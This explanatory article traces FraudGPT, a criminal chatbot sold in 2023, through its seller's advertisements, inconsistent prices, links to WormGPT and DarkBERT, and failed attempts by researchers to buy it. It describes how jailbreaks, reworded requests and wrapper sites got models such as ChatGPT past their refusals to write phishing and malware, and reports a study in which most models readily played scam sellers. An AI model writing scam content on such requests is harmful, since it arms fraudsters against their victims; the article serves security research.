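# FraudGPT, the criminal chatbot advertised on the dark web in July 2023

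## What was advertised in July 2023, and at what price

A seller calling himself CanadianKingpin12 began advertising a chatbot called FraudGPT to criminals on 22 July 2023, on forums, dark-web markets and Telegram. He offered it by subscription as an alternative to ChatGPT without the safety limits. He said it would produce malware, help users profit from stolen payment cards, and write phishing messages, which impersonate a bank or another trusted party to obtain passwords, card details or money. On 25 July the security firm Netenrich published a report on it, and the technology press picked up the name. It is unclear whether anyone who paid received a working product.

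A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on large amounts of text that writes text or code in answer to a request. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, made LLMs familiar to the public. A program that can write a polite letter for a bank can also write one for a scammer posing as the bank, so the companies add restraints. *Malla* (Lin, Liao and colleagues, 2024), a study of criminal services built on LLMs, describes usage policies that forbid malicious code and scams, filters that check the text a model produces, and extra training with human feedback that makes harmful answers less likely. These restraints lead chatbots to refuse some harmful requests, but not reliably, even now. In *I Do Intend to Deliver* (2026), researchers told ten off-the-shelf models to play the seller in an online marketplace scam, and eight of them did so in almost every conversation, with no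 trickery in the prompt.

In 2023 chatbots' refusals were still a nuisance to offenders, because criminals want advice on illegal topics, as Sancho and Ciancaglini pointed out in *Hype vs. Reality*, a report for the security company Trend Micro. Members of Hack Forums, an English-language hacking forum, had a section called "Dark AI" where they swapped jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to answer requests it was trained to refuse. OpenAI kept disabling the ones that worked. People using an uncensored model, a downloadable model that never had refusal training or has had it removed, don't need to keep finding new jailbreaks, but somebody has to set the model up and run it. Offenders also wanted anonymity, which an account with an American software company does not offer.

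A criminal chatbot was offered for a monthly fee and marketed to offenders as free of the usual limits. It might run on a model the seller had adapted himself, or it might be a wrapper, a service with its own name and web page that passes requests on to someone else's model. A customer would have trouble telling which from the chat window.

The seller advertised on dark-web markets, forums and Telegram. The dark web consists of sites that people reach through software such as Tor, which hides the location of both visitor and site. Markets there look much like ordinary shopping sites, where vendors list drugs, forged documents or stolen card numbers and collect reviews. Buyers pay in cryptocurrency, and the market may hold the money in escrow until the goods arrive. The operator can also shut the site and keep everyone's balance, which traders call an exit scam. People use forums to talk as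 well as trade. Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues (2026), in *All the Pieces Matter!*, counted 17,282 posts and 82,493 comments between 2018 and early 2026 in the main carding section of one dark-web forum, Dread (carding is the trade in stolen payment-card data, and its use). Telegram is an ordinary phone app in which the owner of a channel broadcasts to any number of subscribers. It has no market operator who could steal the money or hold it in escrow for the buyer.

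Cybercriminals were already selling access by the month before FraudGPT. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) describes how makers of hard-to-use hacking tools found they earned more by renting out access, with customer support, than by selling the tools.

### Netenrich's report

Netenrich's *FraudGPT*, a short blog post by the researcher Rakesh Krishnan, appeared on 25 July 2023. Krishnan had found the chatbot advertised on several dark-web markets and on Telegram, where the seller had opened a channel on 23 June. The post reproduces the seller's feature list and prices, along with screenshots, and compares the tool with WormGPT, another criminal chatbot that had gone on sale a few weeks earlier. The seller claimed to be a verified vendor on six markets, and Krishnan suspected he had moved to Telegram because such markets often end in exit scams.

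Krishnan did not report testing the tool. The post inferred from "promoted content", the seller's own pictures, that an offender could use FraudGPT to draft an email likely to make its recipients click on a malicious link. Krishnan began by calling it a "potential AI tool". On the same day, *Netenrich Tracks Emergence of FraudGPT AI Bot that Accelerates Cyberattacks* (Gately, 2023) stated without that qualification that the bot "can craft spear phishing emails", which are phishing emails aimed at a particular person. The article also quotes Krishnan's colleague John Bambenek, who warned that the existence of such tools "doesn't mean they'll get traction among cybercriminals".

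According to VPNOverview, a consumer security site, the seller claimed that the tool was fast and stable, put no limits on prompts, protected privacy, could use different AI models and was updated every other week. One screenshot shows a request for a short, professional spam text aimed at customers of two American banks. The answer is a couple of polite sentences asking the customer to follow a link. Most chatbots of 2023 could have produced it, and a person could have written it in a minute. If the screenshot is genuine, a model wrote the text, but the text doesn't show which one. The Hacker News, a security news site, reported that nobody knew which LLM the system used. The Decoder, an AI news site, said the screenshots suggested a custom web interface, which a wrapper around an existing model would also have.

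The Hacker News also quoted the sales pitch, which begins "If your [sic] looking for a Chat GPT alternative".

### The advertised uses

Krishnan's feature list has twelve entries, but two of them (round-the-clock escrow and "3,000+ confirmed sales/reviews") are not chatbot features.

Some of the listed features involve writing phishing pages, scam pages and scam letters. Krishnan thought emails of this sort would be especially useful for business email compromise, in which a scammer poses as a manager or supplier to get an employee to pay. An ordinary chatbot that can write a payment reminder or lay out a login page can also produce a fraudulent one, so the seller only needs a model that doesn't refuse. Such a model could also teach the customer to code or hack, and produce at least simple versions of most of what the list calls malicious code and hacking tools, though any of this output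 might be poor.

In other entries, the seller claims FraudGPT can find leaks, vulnerabilities, and useful "groups, sites, markets". These claims are harder to believe, because an LLM on its own can draw only on its training text. To find last week's leak, it would need a live connection to a search engine or a database, and neither is on the list. Without one, a chatbot will usually still answer, but the answer may be out of date or made up.

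In the carding entries, the seller offered to find "non-VBV bins" and "cardable sites". A BIN is the set of leading digits on a card that identifies the bank behind it. VBV stands for Verified by Visa, an extra check in which the bank asks the cardholder for a password or code. A non-VBV bin is a range of cards that skip this check, and a cardable site is a shop where a stolen card is likely to go through. Banks and shops change their checks all the time, so lists of either go out of date. Carders were already trading this information, and a chatbot could repeat some of it, but a buyer can't tell from an advertisement whether it is current.

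The advertisement also promised "undetectable malware". Krebs on Security (2023), the site of the journalist Brian Krebs, explains the sales term "fully undetectable" as meaning that virtually all the major antivirus products miss the file. That describes one file tested against one set of scanners on one day, and the file may be caught later because antivirus makers update their products. No advertisement could prove the claim for everything a chatbot will write. Lin and colleagues tested code from nine other criminal services on VirusTotal, a website that checks files with many antivirus engines. Some of the code went undetected, so the claim is not absurd for an LLM, but they had no sample of FraudGPT to check.

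The list does little to set FraudGPT apart. *Dark AI tools*, by Margarita Del Val, an analyst at the security firm Outpost24, notes that all the criminal chatbots on sale that summer had similar features. They differed in price.

### The prices

Netenrich reported prices of $200 a month and $1,700 a year, and The Hacker News added a six-month price of $1,000. Outpost24, working from the seller's main posts, found prices of half that or less. The security company Trustwave reported price ranges from several boards. DarkOwl, a firm that indexes the dark web, found the $200 and $1,700 prices on a carding forum. Its *How Cyber Criminals Exploit AI Large Language Models like ChatGPT* (2023) also reports the oddest figure, $70 for twelve months of a "ChatGPT Fraud Bot", listed under CanadianKingpin12's name on Kingdom Market, a dark-web market.

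| Source | 1 month | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Netenrich, with The Hacker News for six months | $200 | – | $1,000 | $1,700 |
| Outpost24 | $90 | $200 | $500 | $700 |
| Trustwave, several boards | $90–200 | $230–450 | $500–1,000 | $800–1,700 |
| DarkOwl, carding forum | $200 | – | – | $1,700 |
| DarkOwl, Kingdom Market | – | – | – | $70 |
| Sancho and Ciancaglini, Telegram | $90 | – | – | – |
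| Lin and colleagues | €90 | – | – | – |

The highest yearly price is 24 times the lowest. The $70 listing may be for a different product, since it does not use the name FraudGPT. But Netenrich's captions also call the product "Chat GPT Fraud Bot", and Sancho and Ciancaglini found that the first Telegram posts gave no product name at all, so the product probably had no fixed name yet. The $70 could also be a typo for $700, the yearly price Outpost24 gives. DarkOwl's article neither confirms this nor rules it out, and the listing was no longer on the market when DarkOwl wrote.

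Trustwave suggested that the difference in prices might come from the fees that different boards charge, greed, an imitator using the seller's nickname, or an attempt to cash in on high demand. Fees look like the weakest of these explanations, because a board would have to keep more than half of the buyer's money to turn a $90 subscription into a $200 one. An imitator is quite possible, since a nickname is easy to copy, and Outpost24 found a Telegram profile under a similar name that it attributed to a "sloppy scammer". Greed and opportunism are hard to tell apart from outside. A seller who pays little or nothing for each new customer can ask $200 in one place and $90 in another to see what buyers will pay.

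The lowest prices Trustwave reported for one, three and six months of FraudGPT ($90, $230 and $500) are the same as those charged for WormGPT by an account that Outpost24 identified as WormGPT's developer. The two products could have had a common supplier, or one seller could equally have copied the other's prices.

At $200 a month, FraudGPT would have cost more than any of the 14 criminal services in Lin and colleagues' price list, where the most expensive subscription was $199. DarkOwl found that a user of XSS, a mainly Russian-speaking cybercrime forum, had warned others against FraudGPT on 7 August 2023 and offered to prove that it did not work well. Rapid7's *Criminal AI-as-a-Service in 2026* (2026) gives the launch price as "a few hundred dollars per month", which is more than any monthly price in the table, but Rapid7 warns that fraud and rebranding make all prices in this market unreliable.

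### "3,000+ confirmed sales"

The seller advertised more than 3,000 confirmed sales, a figure The Hacker News reported as the seller's claim. Sancho and Ciancaglini took it to mean more than 3,000 successful users of the AI service, at $90 a month.

Outpost24 found the same number in a post announcing the seller's return from a "vacation". In it, he described himself as a leading fraud vendor since 2019, with "over 3,000+ confirmed sales and 1,000+ confirmed positive reviews". There the number covers his whole career, which he had spent selling other illegal services on short-lived markets. The figure in the FraudGPT advertisements almost certainly came from this earlier record. Netenrich published the claim three days after the first advertisement, so 3,000 subscriptions would have meant a thousand new customers a day. The screenshots that VPNOverview describes also include an offer of a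 free month for the first 20 buyers, which would be strange if thousands had already paid.

The claim of 3,000 sales also implies implausibly high revenue. If 3,000 people had each bought a single month, the seller would have taken $270,000 at $90 or $600,000 at $200. Lin and colleagues traced payments to two cryptocurrency addresses that they attributed to WormGPT, then the better-known product. Between 20 July and 12 September 2023, the addresses received 27 payments in Bitcoin and 57 in Ethereum, which the study valued at $28,325. The lower FraudGPT figure is more than nine times that. WormGPT's maker told Krebs on Security in August that roughly 200 customers had paid.

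Even $28,325 may be too high. Lin and colleagues also give the amounts in coins, about 0.241 bitcoin and 2.41 ether, which were worth roughly $10,000 to $12,000 at the exchange rates of the time. The dollar values imply a price of about $111,000 per bitcoin, but a bitcoin cost roughly $25,000 to $30,000 that summer. Either the coin amounts or the dollar amounts must be wrong.

It is also uncertain who received the money. WormGPT's maker announced the end of the project on 8 or 9 August, but the payments continued for another month, and storefront websites using the name were still online in June 2024, so some buyers may have been paying impostors. The trace could also have missed real customers, because WormGPT had been on sale since late June, three weeks before the first traced payment, and its maker may have had other payment addresses. Lin and colleagues published no payment trail for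 FraudGPT, and the only known source for the figure of 3,000 sales is its seller.

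## The seller, DarkBART and DarkBERT, and the link to WormGPT

CanadianKingpin12 sold FraudGPT but told customers that he had not made it. In the post offering access, quoted by Outpost24, he wrote, "I am not involved in the creation or development of this bot." He said that his role was to connect buyers to "the source" and that they were responsible for what they did with the tool. Sancho and Ciancaglini found that the administrator of his Telegram channel, Cashflow Cartel, likewise claimed to be only a reseller.

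Several news sites called him the maker anyway. Dark Reading's *'DarkBERT' GPT-Based Malware Trains Up on the Entire Dark Web* called him the "developer" and "inventor", and Datanami (2023) called him the "creator". Basan (2023), in *New AI Threats Emerge as FraudGPT Creator Unleashes DarkBERT and DarkBART*, called him the creator of FraudGPT and potentially of WormGPT. Security Boulevard's *After WormGPT and FraudGPT, DarkBERT and DarkBART are on the Horizon* (2023) instead called him the creator of WormGPT and possibly of FraudGPT. All four were reporting on an undercover conversation in which he had talked about developing other chatbots, which may be why they thought he had made these. Cisco Talos, the security research group of the network company Cisco, later also called him "the developer behind FraudGPT".

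His denial is weak evidence by itself, because it appears in a disclaimer and he had an obvious interest in distancing himself from the product. But WormGPT's seller disclaimed responsibility for how customers used his bot without denying that he built it, and FraudGPT's seller could have done the same. If he had trained his own model, he would also have had good reason to boast about it in his advertisement.

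### His record as a vendor

The seller traded as CanadianSmoker12 before the summer of 2023 and reminded customers of this on a carding market. DarkOwl also linked the seller to that name, and found an advertisement for one of the seller's later chatbots under the name canadiansmoker. Outpost24 lists several more aliases and thinks one person, probably a man, was behind them, partly because the word "myself" appears so often in the posts.

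He claimed a record as a vendor since 2019 and named six dark-web markets: ToRReZ, World, Kingdom, Vice City, WHM and AlphaBay. Netenrich's list, which SecureWorld reproduces, also has six names, but has Empire and Versus instead of Kingdom and Vice City. The mismatch may not mean much, since he could have used all eight markets and named six at a time. Still, his record rests largely on his own word, and customers can't look up a vendor's old reviews on a market that has shut. Outpost24 did find that he was well known and well liked among other traders. It names carding and money laundering as his services, and he was still selling them on Cashflow Cartel alongside the chatbots. Much of this history points to skill as a seller, but none of it suggests that he could build a language model.

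Krishnan had attributed the seller's move to Telegram to exit scams, but SlashNext, a Californian company that sells protection against phishing, attributed it to bans. According to Enterprise Security Tech's *New AI-Powered Cybercrime Tools FraudGPT and DarkBERT Raise Security Concerns* (2023), he first tried lower-level forums on the ordinary web, which removed many of his threads, and he moved to Telegram to escape further bans. The bans may explain why he came to rely on Telegram, but they can't explain why he opened a channel there, because he did so on 23 June, a month before he first advertised FraudGPT.

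### What he told an undercover buyer

The undercover buyer was Daniel Kelley, who had already made WormGPT famous. *WormGPT* (2023), his post for SlashNext, describes him in its author's note as a "reformed black hat computer hacker" (a black hat is a hacker who breaks the law). For that post he had asked WormGPT to write an email pressing an employee to pay a fake invoice, and he found the result "remarkably persuasive". He then posed as a customer to contact CanadianKingpin12, and SlashNext published his account on 1 August.

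Kelley mainly wanted to know whether FraudGPT was better than WormGPT, and the seller insisted that it was. No account of the conversation mentions a test of FraudGPT like the one Kelley had run on WormGPT, so this is only the seller's opinion of their own product.

The seller then named two more products, DarkBART and DarkBERT. ExtremeTech's *WormGPT, FraudGPT Are Just the 'Tip of the Iceberg,' Warn Security Experts* quotes his message: "I have 2 new bots that I haven't made available to the public yet." Toulas writes in the news site BleepingComputer that both would have live internet access and work with Google Lens, Google's image-recognition tool, so users could send pictures with their text.

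Outpost24 found a Telegram channel promoting DarkBERT that dated from 25 July, and the seller announced both DarkBART and DarkBERT on Cashflow Cartel on 26 July. SlashNext came across FraudGPT only on 25 July, so unless Kelley reached the seller within about a day, the bots were already on sale when the seller offered an exclusive preview of them.

The name DarkBART seems to be a mistake. The seller described the bot as a "dark version of google Bart AI", but Google's chatbot was called Bard. BART is an unrelated language model that Facebook's researchers published in 2019. In his forum advertisements, the seller called the bot DarkBARD. Dark Reading repeated "Google BART AI" without correcting it, and DarkOwl described DarkBard and "DarkBART" as separate products.

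Bard could already do both of the things he promised. It could search the web, and Google had added Lens to it in July 2023, so a wrapper around Bard might have offered these features with little work. No one has shown that DarkBARD was such a wrapper, but Sancho and Ciancaglini suspected that his chatbots passed requests on to ChatGPT or Bard through stolen accounts, using a VPN to hide where the requests came from and a jailbreak to get them answered. They pointed out that WormGPT had taken a team months to build, whereas this seller produced four products almost at once: FraudGPT, DarkBARD, DarkBERT and DarkGPT. Training four separate models would have meant paying for development and computing four times. His advertisements gave each product a different price but did not clearly explain what each could do.

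He also sent Kelley a video of DarkBERT, which presented the bot as the product of "specialized training on a vast corpus of text from the Dark Web", as quoted by Dark Reading. He claimed its uses included spreading ransomware, attacking critical infrastructure and supplying information on zero-day vulnerabilities, which are flaws the software's maker has not had a chance to fix. Datanami presents these as uses the seller had in mind, while Toulas reports that the malicious version "has been tuned for" them, which nobody outside had checked. Like the screenshots in his advertisements, the video can't show which model wrote the answers or what text it was trained on.

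Kelley also noticed that the seller contradicted himself, saying first that he was developing DarkBERT and later that he merely had access to it. Kelley knew of another DarkBERT, a research model made by the South Korean company S2W, and suspected that the seller had obtained it and was passing it off as his own. S2W gave the model to academics who applied from a university email address, and Kelley noted that such an address costs about $3 on a dark-web forum. He could not confirm any of this.

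### S2W's DarkBERT

Kelley's theory runs into a technical problem, because S2W's DarkBERT is not a chatbot.

The model behind a chatbot writes by predicting the next word, adding it to the text and predicting again. S2W's DarkBERT is instead an encoder, which reads a whole passage at once and turns each word into a list of numbers reflecting its context. It learns by guessing hidden words from the words on either side. Researchers can then train it further to sort texts into categories, but it isn't trained to hold a conversation.

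In *DarkBERT*, published in May 2023, Jin, Jang and colleagues describe a model they built to help investigators who would otherwise have to read through the dark web by hand. They collected about 6.1 million English-language pages from sites on Tor. After removing duplicates and pages with little content, they had 5.83 gigabytes of text, or 5.20 gigabytes once they had also masked or deleted sensitive details. They then spent about 15 days using the dark-web text to further train RoBERTa, an existing encoder from Facebook that had been trained on English from the ordinary web.

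They tried the result on jobs that a security analyst might hand over:

- **Finding leak sites**, where ransomware gangs publish stolen files to put pressure on victims. DarkBERT scored 84 on a measure that combines missed pages and false alarms, with 100 as a perfect score. The best of the general-purpose encoders scored 71 on the same cleaned-up text.
- **Flagging forum threads that deserve attention**, such as offers of a company's stolen data. DarkBERT scored 54 against 29 for the best of the others, but it still missed more than half of the threads that human experts had marked.
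- **Filling in a missing word.** The researchers hid the word "MDMA" in the title of an advertisement for Dutch ecstasy pills. DarkBERT's guesses included "pills" and "oxy". A similar model trained on a Reddit drugs forum suggested "singer" and "driver", presumably because "Dutch" so often comes before an occupation.

On the simpler job of sorting dark-web pages by topic, DarkBERT beat plain RoBERTa by only about one point.

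None of this is much use to somebody who wants a phishing email. You could make an encoder write by having it fill one blank after another, but the results would be poor. The version of RoBERTa that Jin and colleagues started from is also small, with about 125 million parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns), compared with six billion in GPT-J, the model that WormGPT's makers said they used. S2W's model would also have been a poor source of stolen data, because Jin and colleagues planned to release only the version trained on the masked text, and they could not get private details out of it in their tests.

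A criminal with a copy of S2W's model could perhaps have used it to pick out useful dark-web pages for a chatbot, but he would still have needed the chatbot. The cheap university email address shows that an impostor might have obtained the model, but not that this seller did. Sancho and Ciancaglini doubted that S2W was offering it to outsiders, and thought the two products probably shared only a name. That is the more likely explanation, since the paper had come out two months earlier and the name "DarkBERT" suits a criminal chatbot.

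Dark Reading and Basan gave conflicting accounts of the two DarkBERTs, though both were summarising the same SlashNext post. Dark Reading reported that S2W's model would power DarkBART and that the seller's DarkBERT was "wholly separate from the Korean AI". Basan wrote that the seller's DarkBERT might be based on S2W's.

### WormGPT

WormGPT had been around for longer. Its seller, who called himself Last, announced it on Hack Forums in March 2023 as a project in development and put it on sale there in late June. In mid-July he also began advertising it on Exploit, a Russian-language forum used by more serious criminals.

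Last told Krebs on Security that WormGPT had used GPT-J 6B since its launch. The claim is plausible because GPT-J is an open model from 2021 that anyone can download. Sancho and Ciancaglini thought WormGPT was probably the only real custom model mentioned on Hack Forums. Last said its advantage was his large dataset, but outsiders don't know what was in it. He conceded that anyone who tested WormGPT would see "no difference from any other uncensored AI".

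It isn't clear who made WormGPT. Krebs on Security describes Last as its core developer, although Last said he did only 30 to 35 percent of the work and other coders contributed. Outpost24 thinks he was just the seller. On 15 July he wrote that "their developer" was thinking of buying the whole project, and the next day a new Telegram channel appeared, controlled by someone called darkstux. Outpost24 considers it realistic that Last sold the project to darkstux and that both kept offering the tool afterwards.

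On 8 August Krebs on Security identified Last, who had agreed to an interview, as a 23-year-old Portuguese programmer. He closed WormGPT that day or the next and blamed the publicity. His channel and darkstux's closed on the same day. In his farewell message he wrote that anyone could get similar results from GPT-J or a jailbroken ChatGPT.

Scientific American's *Criminal AI is Here* tells this story and then says that FraudGPT, DarkBERT and DarkBARD "followed", as if they were successors, but all three were on sale while WormGPT was still running.

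### One maker or one shop?

The claim that the same people made FraudGPT and WormGPT dates from the week Netenrich reported FraudGPT. In SC Media's *New AI phishing tool FraudGPT tied to same group behind WormGPT*, Netenrich's John Bambenek said his team believed it was "likely the same actor", though the headline omits "likely". He compared the group to a start-up looking for its market, with FraudGPT meant for quick, high-volume phishing and WormGPT for longer attacks with malware and ransomware. Bambenek referred to "reports" but gave no technical evidence, and the distinction he drew between the tools is hard to reconcile with FraudGPT's advertisements, which also promised malware.

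Kelley saw "foundational similarities" between the two tools, though the published accounts don't explain what these were. The seller never explicitly admitted to being responsible for both, but Kelley found it plausible that he was, because it became clear that the seller "could facilitate the sale of both products". DarkOwl saw CanadianKingpin12 selling access to WormGPT on several forums and markets, which independently supports Kelley's point about sales.

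So he sold both, or at least offered to, but that doesn't mean he made either of them. He described himself as a middleman, and WormGPT had other middlemen. On 21 July Last warned customers that he had only two official sales threads and that everyone else was a reseller or a scammer.

FraudGPT may also have been WormGPT under another name. The matching prices and the similarities Kelley noted would fit this, and it would have been easy to do. According to Outpost24, a careless customer published the address of WormGPT's programming interface, through which other software could send it requests, on 21 July. The interface required no password, so anyone with the address could use WormGPT for free. CanadianKingpin12 announced FraudGPT the following day. This may well be a coincidence, and nobody has reported FraudGPT sending requests to WormGPT's server. But the open interface means that he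 could have sold WormGPT's answers as his own product without knowing its makers or paying them.

Shared code, a shared server, payments into the same account or an admission would be evidence that FraudGPT and WormGPT had the same developer. Outpost24 was in a position to find some of this, because its analysts had identified the machine that hosted WormGPT's login page by reconstructing a partly hidden internet address from Last's screenshots. But they found no direct relation between CanadianKingpin12 and Last, who called himself Laste on Exploit. The only apparent connection was the Telegram profile that used the same picture as Laste, which the analysts blamed on a "sloppy scammer". They were probably right, since a profile picture is easy to copy.

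The two men's histories don't overlap much either. Last had sold malware on Hack Forums, including Arctic Stealer, a program that stole data and recorded keystrokes, while CanadianKingpin12 came from the carding markets. They could have worked together as programmer and salesman, but nobody has produced a message or a payment that connects them. The evidence that the tools shared a reseller is fairly good, but the claim that they shared an author is little more than a guess that news sites repeated. Toulas, for instance, states that FraudGPT and the planned Bard-style bot were "the work of the same individual", meaning CanadianKingpin12, who had told his customers that FraudGPT was not his work.

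### The deletions of August 2023

On 3 August, less than two weeks after he began advertising FraudGPT, CanadianKingpin12 started removing every sign that he had sold AI tools. Outpost24 saw the announcements disappear from Cashflow Cartel. He erased the content of his forum posts by editing them, and his demonstration videos disappeared from YouTube. The DarkBERT Telegram channel stayed up, but its administrator's account no longer existed.

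Outpost24 does not know why he did it. Publicity is an obvious possible reason, since SlashNext had published Kelley's conversation two days earlier and he would have learned that one of his customers was a researcher. The exposure of Last can't have been the cause, because Krebs on Security did not publish until 8 August. He may also have lost access to whatever "source" he was reselling, or have taken enough money from buyers and decided to leave before they complained. The following year, Trend Micro's *Surging Hype* found criminals again selling products called WormGPT and DarkBERT.

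## Attempts to buy and test FraudGPT

The best evidence that FraudGPT worked is the seller's demonstration video. Trustwave published stills from it. One shows code the chatbot wrote for a fake Bank of America page, and another shows a text message it wrote to get the recipient to follow a link. The caption calls the code "working", but Trustwave's post doesn't mention anyone running it.

Trustwave's researcher tested whether ChatGPT could do what the criminal chatbots advertised. The researcher had no copy of WormGPT, so they compared ChatGPT's answers with published samples, including the fake-invoice email that Kelley had obtained from WormGPT. When the researcher presented the job as legitimate, ChatGPT wrote a Python script to the same specification as a piece of WormGPT malware. It refused to write the phishing email at first, but produced a politer version when the researcher reworded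 the request. Trustwave concluded that for these samples "there is not much difference between WormGPT and ChatGPT", provided the user words the request well.

That conclusion doesn't cover FraudGPT. The researcher reports trying to match only one FraudGPT sample, the text message, and ChatGPT fell short. Its messages were convincing but "far from the malicious content" in the seller's video, and it refused explicit requests for malicious samples. So the video shows something that an ordinary ChatGPT user in 2023 could not easily get. The obstacle was probably ChatGPT's refusals rather than a lack of ability, in which case an uncensored model or a jailbroken ChatGPT could have written the same message.

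A seller can also record twenty answers for his video and keep only the best one, or build a page that displays text he wrote himself. Even a genuine recording would show only that he had a working chatbot on the day he filmed it, and buyers might still have received nothing.

The seller of BlackhatGPT, another chatbot from that summer, used demonstration videos to promote it as a new criminal model. In *Back to the Hype*, Ciancaglini and Sancho (2024) describe connecting to a web address visible in one of the videos and finding that the product was only a web page that added a jailbreak to each request and sent it to OpenAI. Nobody has reported a similar slip in FraudGPT's video, and it's hard to look for one now that the seller's YouTube uploads are gone.

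The same article lists FraudGPT among offers that came with no demonstration and describes it as a possible scam. This contradicts both Trustwave and the pair's August 2023 report, which mentions the seller's demo videos. The pair may have been looking at a newer advertisement, since the one they describe gave the size of the training data, which was not in the feature list Krishnan published in July 2023.

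### The payment that brought nothing

Lin and colleagues, at Indiana University, tried to buy FraudGPT as part of a wider study. They used 145 search terms to collect 13,353 listings from nine underground markets and forums, covering 30 November 2022 to 12 October 2023. They used GPT-4 to make a first selection, then checked the text and pictures by hand. This left 25 listings for 14 services. The researchers asked each seller for a free sample and offered to pay only if they did not get one. They obtained nine services, two of them free, under rules that their university's ethics board had approved.

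The five chatbots the researchers could not obtain were FraudGPT, WormGPT, BlackhatGPT, DarkBERT and DarkBARD. CanadianKingpin12 had offered four of them. The DarkBERT vendor grew suspicious when the researchers asked about the chatbot's capabilities and performance, and turned them down. For FraudGPT, WormGPT and BlackhatGPT, they found websites that promised to email access automatically after a cryptocurrency payment. They paid but never received access.

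This result doesn't prove that FraudGPT was fake, because WormGPT failed the same test and had existed. Lin and colleagues may have paid an impostor for WormGPT. The WormGPT site they cite advertised a "v4", although Last is only known to have sold two versions, and Outpost24 quotes him telling customers on 21 July, "We don't have any website". An impostor could have run the FraudGPT site as well. Lin and colleagues don't say when they paid or who ran the site, and CanadianKingpin12 had begun deleting his AI advertisements on 3 August. The addresses in their references show that both shops used the same installation of BTCPay Server, a program for taking cryptocurrency payments, but unrelated shops can share an installation, so they may not have had the same owner.

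BlackhatGPT's video was made with a working wrapper, but the researchers who paid for BlackhatGPT got nothing. The same could be true of FraudGPT.

Lin and colleagues found other customers reporting scams involving FraudGPT, DarkBERT and DarkBARD in a Hack Forums thread about WormGPT's closure. *Cybercriminals can’t agree on GPTs*, a study of four criminal forums by the security company Sophos, records the same accusation against FraudGPT. But forum users also called WormGPT a scam. Separately, a Hack Forums user noted that their WormGPT licence had stopped working. Some scam accusations may therefore come from people who had access and lost it.

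The XSS user who offered on 7 August to prove that FraudGPT was ineffective may have logged in and found that it worked poorly, since people don't usually call a chatbot ineffective if they never managed to log in. This is the closest thing to evidence that a customer used FraudGPT, but DarkOwl reports only the offer of proof, so the user may have been guessing like everyone else.

Lin and colleagues followed the 25 listings from August 2023 to March 2024. Only FraudGPT's was no longer active, which fits the seller's deletions. This is weak evidence of whether the product worked, because sellers also left listings up for services that had stopped running. By March 2024, only four of the nine services the researchers had obtained were still running.

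Somebody was still promoting DarkBERT and DarkBARD after the deletions began. The study cites advertisements for both on Telegraph, a publishing site that puts the date in each page's address, and both addresses are dated 13 August. Either the seller had changed his mind within ten days or someone else had started using the names.

### What the nine obtainable services could do

The services that Lin and colleagues did obtain show what a seller could offer in 2023 without training a model. The researchers sent each service 31 requests taken from the sellers' advertisements and repeated each request three times. They then counted how many answers contained code that would compile, a phishing email that was easy to read, or a phishing page that a browser could display.

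| Service | Price | What it ran on | Code compiled | Email readable | Page displayed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EscapeGPT | $64.98 a month | GPT-3.5 | 67% | 50% | 100% |
| DarkGPT | $0.78 for 50 messages | Davinci-003 | 65% | 87% | 33% |
| Evil-GPT | $10 | Davinci-003 | 57% | 93% | 20% |
| WolfGPT | $150 | Davinci-002 | 52% | 100% | 13% |
| CodeGPT | 10 forum tokens | Jailbreak prompts | 29% | 27% | 13% |
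| BadGPT | $120 a month | GPT-3.5 | 22% | 13% | 13% |
| FreedomGPT | $10 for 100 messages | Luna AI Llama2 Uncensored | 21% | 87% | 0% |
| MakerGPT | 10 forum tokens | Jailbreak prompts | 11% | 0% | 13% |
| XXXGPT | $90 a month | GPT-3.5 | 5% | 0% | 27% |

GPT-3.5 and the two Davinci models belonged to OpenAI, and anyone could download Luna AI Llama2 Uncensored. None of the nine services ran on a model its seller had trained. The DarkGPT in the table is probably not the product of the same name that CanadianKingpin12 sold for a one-time fee of $200.

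The percentages for emails and pages come from only five requests each, so a few lucky answers could change them a lot. Still, EscapeGPT, a wrapper around GPT-3.5, produced a displayable phishing page every time. A seller without their own model could therefore have produced a fake Bank of America page like the one in FraudGPT's video. Price was a poor predictor of quality, as BadGPT cost $120 a month and did badly at everything.

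The services did worse on harder tasks. Lin and colleagues asked them for programs that would exploit two known flaws in VICIdial, a piece of call-centre software. Of the resulting programs, 22 compiled, but none worked when run against a copy of VICIdial. More than a third of the 22 only printed a description of the flaw. In a test with 83 people in the United States, the chatbots' phishing was also easier to recognise than other phishing. Participants recognised 78 percent of the chatbots' phishing emails, against 69 percent of phishing emails from before GPT-3.5, and 73 percent of the chatbots' phishing websites, against 58 percent of ordinary ones. The researchers had hidden the sender addresses and links, which people often rely on, so the figures compare only the content.

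### Talos and the "crack"

Cisco Talos described its attempt to get into FraudGPT in 2025. Its researchers contacted CanadianKingpin12 on Telegram and, after what they call considerable negotiation, received a username and password for a FraudGPT site on the dark web. The login did not work, and CanadianKingpin12 then asked them for cryptocurrency to buy a "crack" for the login page.

A crack modifies a program so that it runs without a valid licence. This can work for software on the customer's own computer, but a website normally checks passwords on the operator's server, which the customer can't modify. If a customer can't log in, the operator can issue a new password. Either CanadianKingpin12 was inventing a reason to ask for more money, or he had no control over the site he was selling access to.

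Cisco Talos concluded that the seller had no working product and was cheating buyers out of their cryptocurrency. Several other victims gave the same account. Unlike a buyer who pays an anonymous shop, Talos dealt directly with someone using the original seller's name. His request for more money makes an innocent technical fault unlikely.

But the person Talos dealt with may not have been the man who advertised FraudGPT in July 2023. A Telegram handle can change hands, and anyone can register a similar one, as the "sloppy scammer" of 2023 had done. Talos doesn't say when the negotiation took place or how its researchers knew whom they were dealing with. The site's feature list repeated the ten chatbot features from July 2023 and added 15 entries, including a service for checking stolen cards, hosting for phishing pages and a scanner for website vulnerabilities. Those would require much more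 than a chatbot. The original seller could have added them, but an impostor could have copied the old list and made up the rest.

None of these researchers, with the possible exception of Krishnan, describes testing a working copy of FraudGPT. Abnormal AI's *Exploring the Cybercrime Underworld*, which announces a webinar with him, promises "a demo from the threat researcher who discovered FraudGPT" but doesn't specify what he would demonstrate. The company's recap, Abnormal Security's *From Theory to Practice* (2024), reports that he gave examples of phishing emails and malware that FraudGPT could produce, but mentions no test. He may have shown the seller's old screenshots.

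### Custom model, wrapper or fraud

A custom model is the least likely explanation. In August 2023, Sancho and Ciancaglini doubted that one seller could have trained four such models, and they found no concrete proof that any of his chatbots worked. Even for FraudGPT, the best known of them, they found only the seller's own promotional material and videos.

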